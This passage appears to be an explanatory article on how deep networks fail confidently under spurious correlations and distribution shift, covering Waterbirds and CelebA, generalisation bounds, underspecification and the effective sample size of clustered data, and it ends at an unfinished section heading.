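# Spurious correlations and broken i.i.d. assumptions as causes of confident failure in deep learning

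## How a model can be accurate, confident and wrong

Deep neural networks often score well on test data that resemble their training data but make many more errors when conditions change, such as with a new camera location, a different hospital or a rephrased question. They are often highly confident in these wrong answers. A common explanation is that the network relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern that held in the training data but not where the network was used. Researchers disagree about how many of the errors this explains.

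*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows, each with the five labels that Clarifai, a commercial image recogniser, scored highest. For a cow on an alpine pasture, "Cow", "Pasture" and "Grass" all scored 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five were "No Person" (0.99), "Water" (0.98), "Beach" (0.97), "Outdoors" (0.97) and "Seashore" (0.97). The top five for a second beach photograph included "Mammal" (0.96) but also lacked "Cow".

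Most of those labels are true, so the mistake is an omission. The scores for the beach photographs are about as high as those for the pasture photograph, so a user who saw only the scores couldn't tell that anything was missing. Three photographs can't establish that the lack of grass caused the omission, since the beach photographs may differ from the pasture one in other ways. Beery and colleagues offer them as anecdote, and went on to run a proper experiment with wildlife cameras.

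### Training, risk and confidence

Supervised classification is the task of predicting a label y for an input x, given correctly labelled examples. A classifier that has to tell cows from camels is a simpler case than Clarifai's recogniser. It is the field's stock example, and Bell and Wang (2024) use it in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. The classifier's developers collect labelled photographs and split them into a training set, which they use to fit the parameters, and a test set, which they hold back to measure accuracy afterwards.

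A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction. If P is the distribution that produces the photographs, the true risk of a model f is its expected loss over everything P could produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Nobody has access to all of P, so training works with the empirical risk, the average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

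Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the parameters that minimise the average loss on the training examples. The i.i.d. assumption, that all examples in training and in use come independently from the same distribution P, connects this average to the expected loss on new examples. A test set that developers split off at random from the same collection will satisfy the assumption about as well as the training set does. It will also contain the same green pastures behind the cows and the same sand behind the camels, so a good test score is evidence only about performance on P.

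For each class k the network computes a number z_k, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model's confidence is the probability it gives its own answer, the largest p_k. If a cow-or-camel network's number for "cow" exceeds its number for "camel" by 5, its confidence is 0.993. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. It is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Softmax probabilities must add up to one, so the network divides the full probability between cow and camel even for a photograph of a ship. The formula does not measure how far the input lies from the training data. (Clarifai's five scores for the pasture add up to 4.93, so they are evidently separate scores for each label, not a softmax.)

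Many networks are also overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use the term for model sizes well beyond the point where training error reaches zero. At that size, many different parameter settings fit the training set perfectly. One might use the shape of the animal, while another might use the colour of the ground and memorise the few cows on sand by details peculiar to each photograph. Both would have zero training error, so training error can't be used to choose between them.

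### Core and spurious features

The shape of a cow is a core feature because it correlates with the label wherever the developers intend to use the model. Grass is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so in use. The word "spurious" is slightly misleading, because the correlation is real. People do photograph cows on grass, and a model that uses the grass makes fewer errors on such photographs. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) intuitively describes spurious features as useful in the training data but unreliable in general. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. That can only be right outside the training data, because the attribute does predict the label within it.

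Statisticians use the term differently, to mean a correlation that is not causal. Such a correlation can still be useful for prediction. In an example from Bell and Wang, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one is a decent predictor of the other even though neither causes the other. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 used a causal definition, while 126 relied on whether a correlation generalises to unseen data and 104 on whether it is relevant to the task.

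If generalisation is the criterion, then what counts as spurious depends on where the model will be used. Grass is a harmless cue for cows when a model sorts more holiday pictures from the same albums, but a bad one when it has to find stray cattle on a beach. Bell and Wang point out that a "natural" change of data could mean photographs from another city or from another continent, that a correlation may hold for the first but not the second, and that researchers rarely specify which they mean. Their complaint seems fair, because calling a feature spurious is an incomplete claim until someone specifies where the model will be used. Using context is not always a fault. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, notes that people rely on context too, and says the harm arises when the background alone is enough to trigger a label for an object that isn't in the picture.

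### How the data can change

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution otherwise. The cow on the beach is an example of natural distribution shift, a change that arises from ordinary differences in place, time, source or population, not from an attempt to make Clarifai fail. In an adversarial attack, someone computes a small change to the pixels to cause an error.

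In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use "natural" only for test sets of unmodified images. They call all edited images synthetic, including adversarial examples, which are altered to fool a model. They tested 204 models trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Robustness to adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence that a model will correctly classify photographs taken in a new setting.

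We can also sort the changes by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, stays fixed. For example, more of the photographs might show beaches, but a photograph of a cow would still be labeled "cow".

Under label shift, the label frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, it starts flagging 5% of patients. The disease looks the same as before but is more common, so the same symptom is now stronger evidence of pneumonia. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. At a prevalence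 of 0.1%, about 1 in 110 people with a cough has pneumonia, but at 5% it is nearly 1 in 3.

The remaining possibility is concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes because the meaning of the label changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, where the correct word for the same drink varies by region. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time.

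These categories can overlap. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time when the input fully determines the label.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the research on spurious features uses two image datasets in which the correlation is known and can be measured by counting images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each image is labeled waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or landbird (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In the test set, each kind is split evenly between water and land. Because every image is a composite, the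 shift between the two sets is synthetic by the definition of Taori and colleagues, though it imitates a natural shift.

CelebA consists of about 200,000 portraits of celebrities, and its spurious correlation was already in the photographs rather than created by pasting images together. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that over 94% of the blond people in the training images are women. In each dataset, the label and the spurious feature together define four groups. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the shares and the last column are calculated from them. The last column gives the accuracy of the best model that uses only the spurious feature.

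| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy from spurious feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |
| Not blond, woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 | 100% |
| Not blond, man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 | 100% |
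| Blond, woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 | 0% |
| Blond, man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 | 0% |

Take the Waterbirds model first. It answers "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background, and never uses the bird. On the training distribution it is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, an average accuracy of 95.0%. (Always answering "landbird" would give 76.8%.) Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature it handles worst, is 0%:

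$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x)=y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

On the evenly split test images, the same model is right exactly half the time. But Sagawa and colleagues weight each group in their reported average by its share of the training set, which brings the model's accuracy back to 95.0%. Published averages of this kind therefore measure in-distribution accuracy, and can be very high even when accuracy on the worst group is zero.

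This model's confidence follows from the training frequencies, because cross-entropy is lowest when its probabilities match them. It gives "landbird" 0.984 on land (3,498 of 3,554 images) and "waterbird" 0.852 on water (1,057 of 1,241). These probabilities are calibrated on the training distribution, meaning that answers with probability p are right in a fraction p of cases. But the model labels all 642 test images of waterbirds on land "landbird" with a confidence of 0.984. It still gives "waterbird" 0.852 on water, although only 22% of the test images with water backgrounds show waterbirds. This is covariate shift when x is the whole image, because the bird still determines the label, but p(y|x) has changed when x is only the background, which is all the model uses.

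Real networks do better than the background-only model, though the difference in average accuracy is small. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM until it fitted the Waterbirds training set perfectly. It reached 97.3% on average, 2.3 points above the background-only model, and 60.0% on the worst group, so it used the birds to a fair extent. A version whose training they stopped early scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, which is close to using the background alone. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also tests a harsher setting with the two mismatched groups removed from training, where the background-only model would make no training errors.

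That calculation doesn't apply to CelebA. Most blond people in the dataset are women, but only 24% of the women are blond, so the best model that uses gender alone answers "not blond" for everybody. Its accuracy is 85.1% on average and 0% for both blond women and blond men. Gender causes harm when a model combines it with evidence from the hair. The odds of being blond are about fifteen times higher for a woman in the training set than for a man, so when the lighting leaves the hair colour in doubt, a model with low average loss will need much stronger evidence from the hair to label a man blond than a woman. The ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues scored 94.8% on average on CelebA and 41.1% on the worst group.

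The terms "majority group" and "minority group" also fit CelebA less neatly than Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, background and label agree in the majority groups and disagree in the minority groups. In CelebA, women who are not blond go against the correlation but are the largest group, so "the minority group" means blond men, as it does in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). The test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 41% has a sampling error of roughly seven points either way, and small differences between methods on that group mean little. Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups that someone defined, so a network could do well on all four and still depend on another feature that nobody labelled.

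## What the classical guarantees assume and why they say little about deep networks

Developers measure worst-group accuracy after training, whereas statistical learning theorists try to guarantee low error on new data using the training error and the set of models that training could have produced. Their simplest theorem covers a finite set of classifiers and uses the two parts of the i.i.d. assumption, independence and a common distribution, in different places.

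### The bound for a finite class

A hypothesis is one particular classifier, such as a network with specific weights, and a class H is the set of hypotheses that training can choose from. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the true risk R(h) is the error rate on P and the empirical risk R̂(h) is the error rate on the n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every hypothesis in H satisfies

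$$|R(h)-\hat{R}(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof starts with a single hypothesis, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Every training example comes from P, so the hypothesis has the same chance R(h) of getting each one wrong, and the expected value of R̂(h) is exactly R(h). This step uses the common distribution. The next step uses independence to limit how far R̂(h) can stray from its expected value. It takes the expected value of an exponential of the total number of errors, which splits into a product of n factors, one per example, if the examples are independent. The result is Hoeffding's inequality:

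$$P\big(|\hat{R}(h)-R(h)|>\varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

But training picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, and might pick one that looks good by luck. The last step, the only one that uses the size of the class, therefore adds up the probability of a large deviation over all |H| hypotheses, which gives at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

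*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a version of the theorem that assumes independence but not a common distribution, and defines R(h) as the expected value of R̂(h). The inequality still holds, but R(h) is then only the average error over the sources of the training examples, and nothing connects it to the examples the model will be used on.

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.006 for one hypothesis, 0.010 for a class of 1,000 and only 0.016 for a class of a billion, because it depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. A network with one million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, which makes the bound 14.9. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. Bringing it down to 1 would take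 about 11 million training examples, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take 1.1 billion.

The single-hypothesis case also explains why a held-out test set works for models of any size. If developers never used the test images to train or choose the network, the network counts as one hypothesis chosen in advance, and 10,000 test images are enough to estimate its error rate on P to within 1.4 percentage points (again with 95% probability). Developers can therefore measure how well a network does on new data from P even when the bound is vacuous, but they still lack an explanation of why it does well.

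Most classes studied in theory contain infinitely many hypotheses, so bounds for two-class problems use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead of the number of hypotheses. A class shatters a set of points if its hypotheses can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. A class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways when n is at least d, so a term of order d ln(n/d) replaces ln|H|.

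The central result of the theory, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, is that a class of hypotheses has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Uniform convergence means that, given enough examples, the empirical risk is probably close to the true risk for all hypotheses in the class at once, whatever the distribution. The number of parameters does not always reflect the VC dimension, which is infinite for the one-parameter sine curves sin(αx). But for neural networks the VC dimension does increase with the number of weights, so it gives no useful guarantee for large networks.

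### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that the problem is more serious than crude mathematics making the bounds too large. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the result, with the same learning rate and other settings as for the true labels. The table shows their results without explicit regularisation (the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions). All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

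| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

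Random labels have no connection with the pictures, so the networks could only memorise them. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks also fitted images made entirely of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%.

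For the small Inception network, training and test accuracy differ by 14 points with true labels and by 90 points with random ones. A bound based on VC dimension is the same in both cases, because it depends on the hypothesis class and the number of training examples, n. To be correct for the random labels it must be at least 0.9, so it can't explain a gap of 0.14. (The finite-class bound for this network is about 19.) Rademacher complexity, a related measure, has the same problem. It measures how well a class can fit random labels, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1 for these networks.

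Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularisation keeps training within a small part of the class by turning the regularisers off. The small Inception network's test accuracy fell from 89.05% to 85.75%, and the ImageNet network's fell from 77.84% to 59.80%. The second loss is substantial, but 59.80% is still far above guessing. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, so these regularisers don't rule out memorisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the random labels also count against the idea that the training algorithm can only reach a small set of simple classifiers, because the same algorithm reached classifiers that fitted arbitrary labels. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, adds that a proof that training converges may reveal nothing about generalisation, since training converges on both true and random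 labels.

### Uniform convergence on the models that training finds

A defender of uniform convergence can reply that the bound only has to cover the classifiers that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, finds when the labels are real. That set may be much smaller than one that also includes networks that memorise random labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability, a general property of learning problems, but may still be unable to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

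Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined bounds that replace the number of parameters with norms, which measure how large the weights are or how far they have moved from their initial values. They trained five-layer networks on varying numbers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. The margin here is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class.

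Test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, but the bounds grew as m^0.68. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60%, so the bounds can't explain why more data helped. They grew because the norms increased with m faster than the rest of the formula could compensate. This growth isn't universal, since these runs updated the weights after every example and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

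Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that choosing a better norm wouldn't always fix this. They constructed learning problems for a linear classifier and for two kinds of very wide network, in which gradient descent finds classifiers with test error at most a small ε. Even when they restricted the class to those classifiers, the best possible uniform convergence bound was at least about 1 − ε, which is nearly vacuous.

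This can happen even though every remaining classifier is accurate, because uniform convergence requires all of them to have an empirical risk close to their true risk on the same sample. Any one sample is a tiny part of what P can produce, so a classifier with a true error of 1% could still get every example in it wrong. In the constructed problems, such a classifier exists for almost any sample, and gradient descent would have found it if it had trained on different data. The decision boundaries are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities that depend on the training set.

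This existence proof shows that the method can fail for gradient descent, not that it fails for every practical network. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open the possibility that uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Benign overfitting and double descent

Fitting the training data perfectly used to be a warning sign, because real data contain noise and a model that fits the noise was expected to predict badly. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. Suppose a random 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, both in training and in use. No classifier can then have a true error below 10%. A classifier that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so the gap between its true and training error is at least 10 points, no matter how much data there is. Sterkenburg and colleagues point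 out that no correct bound on this gap can go below the noise level, even if the classifier is nearly as good as possible.

One analysis of linear models splits the fitted function into a simple part that makes useful predictions and a spiky part that lets the function pass through the noisy training labels without doing much harm to predictions elsewhere.

In a related pattern called double descent, adding parameters to a model first lowers test error and then raises it, as classical theory predicts. The error peaks around the point where the model can just fit all the training data, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Linear regression shows how this can happen. When the number of parameters equals the number of examples, there is typically one solution that fits the data exactly, and it may need extreme weights to fit noisy values. With more parameters, there are infinitely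 many exact solutions. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, which can become smoother as parameters are added.

Wilson notes that physicists and computer scientists described double descent in papers from 1989 onwards, and that simple linear models reproduce both phenomena. He argues that the phenomena are therefore not unique to deep learning and that older theory can explain them.

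### Bounds that reward simplicity

His main tool is a variant of the finite-class bound that does not treat all hypotheses alike. Before seeing the data, someone assigns each hypothesis h a weight π(h), with the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

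If all hypotheses have weight 1/|H|, this is the finite-class bound, except that it has 1/δ in place of 2/δ because it limits the error from one side only. The weights can instead favour hypotheses with short descriptions. A network that compresses to a file of C bits can have a weight π for which ln(1/π) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The bound then depends on the size of the compressed file rather than the number of parameters.

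With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is below 0.1 only if the file is smaller than about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. The million-parameter network takes up 4 million bytes uncompressed. PAC-Bayes bounds need fewer bits because they cover a distribution over acceptable hypotheses instead of a single one. Wilson cites a PAC-Bayes bound that, with a probability of at least 95%, limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%. This is informative, since guessing would have an error of 90%.

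Wilson's explanation for such results is a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some solutions that doesn't forbid the others. He illustrates it with a very high-order polynomial and a penalty that increases with the order of each term. The polynomial fits a line when the data lie on one, but uses its higher-order terms to fit pure noise. He argues that large networks have a similar preference for compressible solutions, and that it often gets stronger with size. This addresses the random labels, because a network that has memorised 50,000 of them can't compress to a small file. The bound is therefore large for that network and small for one that learned real structure.

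This explanation is incomplete. The bound is valid for any weights, but it is small only if the network that fits the data happens to have a large weight. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links an individual model's simplicity to good generalisation the way the classical theory does for whole classes of models. What counts as simple depends on the choice of language or parametrisation, and the claim that simple models predict well is a substantial assumption about the data. For example, when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST with a wavelet transform, the norm of the smallest-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390, but its test error halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

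Both sides seem to be partly right. A compression bound can certify a network after training, while Zhang and colleagues' examples show that a VC-dimension bound cannot. The compression bound doesn't explain why real photographs lead to compressible networks.

### A correct guarantee for the wrong distribution

Everyone in this debate assumes i.i.d. data, so the debate does not address what happens at a new camera location. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the assumption substantial, but add that it is not in question in the puzzle of why networks generalise.

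The Waterbirds dataset shows how little a tight bound would help. Suppose a class has four hypotheses: always answer "landbird", always answer "waterbird", answer by the background, or answer the opposite of the background. With 4,795 training images, the finite-class bound guarantees with 95% confidence that each hypothesis's true error is within 2.3 percentage points of its training error. Answering by the background has a training error of 5.0%, so its true error is guaranteed to be below about 7.3%. This guarantee holds for images from the training distribution, but the same classifier is wrong on about half of the test images, which are split evenly between matching and mismatched backgrounds. A compression bound would not protect against this failure either, even though specifying one of the four hypotheses takes only two bits.

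Arpit, Xiong and Socher (2019), in *Predicting with High Correlation Features*, produced a similar failure in a 56-layer network trained on a coloured version of MNIST. With ordinary training, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on validation images from the training distribution, but close to chance on test images whose colours they had sampled independently of the training set. Even a bound that perfectly explained the validation accuracy would not have predicted the test accuracy.

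### A bound for a different distribution

To get a guarantee for new surroundings, a theorem has to assume something about how they relate to the old ones. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, puts this plainly: if the test data can be arbitrary, generalisation is hopeless. A well-known result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, shows what one would need to know. It is about two-class problems with a source distribution S, which supplies the training data, and a target distribution T, where the model will be used. For every hypothesis h in the class,

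$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The term R_S(h) is the error on the source, which a test set from the same collection measures well.

The middle term compares the two distributions by how often hypotheses in H disagree with each other. Each pair of hypotheses has one disagreement rate on the source and another on the target, and half of d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. Estimating d requires examples from the target but no labels.

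The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_S + R_T that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. It is small if one classifier could do well on both the source and the target. Nobody can know λ in advance, because computing it requires labels from the target, and a developer with plenty of those could measure the model's error there directly.

To prove this, let h* be the hypothesis that achieves λ. On the target, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

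Suppose a hypothesis class for Waterbirds contains two classifiers, one that answers by the background and one that always recognises the bird. The source is the training distribution, and the target is the evenly split test images. The background classifier's source error is 0.05. The two classifiers disagree on 5% of the source and 50% of the target, so the middle term is 0.45. The bird classifier is right everywhere, so λ is zero. The bound for the background classifier is therefore 0.50, which is exactly its target error. The bound for the bird classifier is 0 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.45, although that classifier never makes an error. The theorem is correct in both cases, but it wouldn't help anyone pick the right classifier.

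Large networks can make the middle term larger. If the class is flexible enough, it contains two hypotheses that agree on nearly all inputs that look like the source and disagree on nearly all that look like the target. Half of d then approaches 1 whenever a network can tell the two distributions apart. Concept shift can instead make λ large. If the target had the same images as the source but the opposite labels, the middle term would be zero and λ would be 1, since every hypothesis would misclassify each image in exactly one of the two distributions. This shift could not be detected from unlabelled target images.

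### Equal test scores, different behaviour under shift

The two Waterbirds hypotheses differ in source error by five points, so with enough data a developer could tell them apart before deployment. In the harsher version, with no mismatched training images, their source errors would be identical. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out score. Which one it returns may then depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights.

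They distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which the best predictor on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. For example, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, so a classifier that ignored them would score worse on held-out data. All well-trained models should share a structural defect, while underspecification should make models from the same procedure differ from each other once conditions change.

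To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network with additional pretraining, varying the seed and how they initialised the weights for fine-tuning. They tested all the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur to the ImageNet test images, and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest intensity.

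| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.3) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test set. Their standard test scores also didn't reliably predict which networks would do better on the corrupted images, so choosing the network with the best held-out score wouldn't have helped.

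The results on ObjectNet, the natural shift here, are less favourable to underspecification as an explanation. Accuracy is about 50 points lower than on ImageNet (the two test sets cover different classes, so the comparison is rough), but the standard deviation between ResNet-50s trained with different seeds is only 0.2 points. The networks do differ in which images they get wrong: pairs of them gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, against 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. But they all lose about the same amount of accuracy, which suggests that most of the loss comes from something they share, such as the training data or the architecture. D'Amour and colleagues do describe their method as conservative, since changing the seed reaches only some of the predictors with equal scores.

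They also fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the initial weights, and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The networks' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, by more than they would expect from the small sample of 287 images alone. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a hospital that checked calibration only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

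### Small models have the same problem

Having too many parameters does not explain failure under shift, because small models fail too. The smallest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average duration D of an infection. Early on, the number of cases grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Cases grow by about 20% a day both with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two fits are indistinguishable at first. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 5% with the second.

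D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can substitute for another, so the team built 1,000 predictors with different substitutes. All did about equally well on new British patients, who resembled the training set. Performance varied far more on patients the study classed as non-British, and the correlation between the predictors' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

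Arpit and colleagues also trained a linear model on artificial data with 500 features, some of which predicted the label reliably and some only weakly. With 15,000 examples, it had 30 for every parameter. Without a special penalty, the model still gave weight to weak features, which helps only as long as the distribution stays the same. (Arpit and colleagues assume that the weak features are the ones that will change, but a spurious feature can also be a strong one, like the background in Waterbirds.)

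The failure of the complexity bounds and the failure under shift are separate problems. The bounds are vacuous because the hypothesis class is large, and compression may fix that. Models fail under shift because a feature that lowers error on the training distribution stops working elsewhere, or because the core feature doesn't lower that error enough to be singled out. This can happen with two parameters or a hundred million. Extra parameters may make a network rely on spurious features more, or less, than a small model would, but testing this requires experiments on minority groups, since a better bound on the error under P can't settle it.

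## When samples are not independent

The bounds in the previous section require independent training examples. Many real datasets instead contain clusters of examples that are alike because they share a source. A wildlife camera takes several frames of one animal within a few seconds, a hospital scans the same patient repeatedly, and many web pages are near-copies of other pages. Clustering makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. It can also inflate a test score if examples from one cluster end up in both the training and test sets.

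### Effective sample size

Beery and colleagues ran their main experiment with images from camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when they detect heat or motion. The training set has 13,553 images from only 10 locations. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent examples would estimate a mean as precisely as such a set.

Suppose n examples fall into clusters of m examples each, and someone wants the mean of a quantity with variance σ². Let r be the correlation between two examples from the same cluster. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. The variance of the sum of all n values contains σ² once for each example, plus a covariance of rσ² for each example paired with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster. The sum therefore has variance nσ²(1 + (m − 1)r),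 and dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1+(m-1)r\big)$$

With independent examples it would be σ²/n, so the clustered sample is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent examples. If r is 0, this is n. If r is 1, it is the number of clusters, because every example after the first in a cluster is redundant.

The camera-trap training set has about 1,355 images per location. Nobody has reported r for it, so the value here is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* notes that most such correlations are between 0 and 0.2, though it is about trials on groups of students, not photographs. With r = 0.1,

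$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{13{,}553}{1+1{,}354.3\times 0.1} \approx 99$$

With r = 0.01, the effective sample size would be about 930. For any positive r, it can't exceed the number of clusters divided by r, which is 100 for ten cameras and r = 0.1. In that case, a million more pictures from the same cameras would add less than one independent example, while an eleventh camera could add almost ten.

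The formula assumes clusters of equal size, but some cameras take far more pictures than others. It also uses a single r for all pairs within a cluster, although two frames taken a second apart are more alike than two taken months apart. Finally, it treats different clusters as independent, although neighbouring cameras might photograph the same coyote.

The biggest limitation of the effective sample size is that it describes the precision of one mean, whereas a network learns many features, each with its own r. A rock in front of a camera appears in nearly all of that camera's pictures, so r is close to 1 for backgrounds, and the dataset contains little more than ten examples of them. An animal's posture changes from visit to visit, so r is much lower for posture. The figure of 99 therefore does not predict how well a network will learn from these images.

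Clustering also weakens Hoeffding's inequality. If the clusters are independent and equally large, the inequality still holds with the number of clusters in place of n, since a cluster's error rate is a number between 0 and 1. For one classifier chosen in advance, 13,553 independent images would give its error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 95% probability, but ten cameras give it only to within 43 points. The 43-point figure is a worst case, because it allows for r = 1.

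### Random and grouped splits

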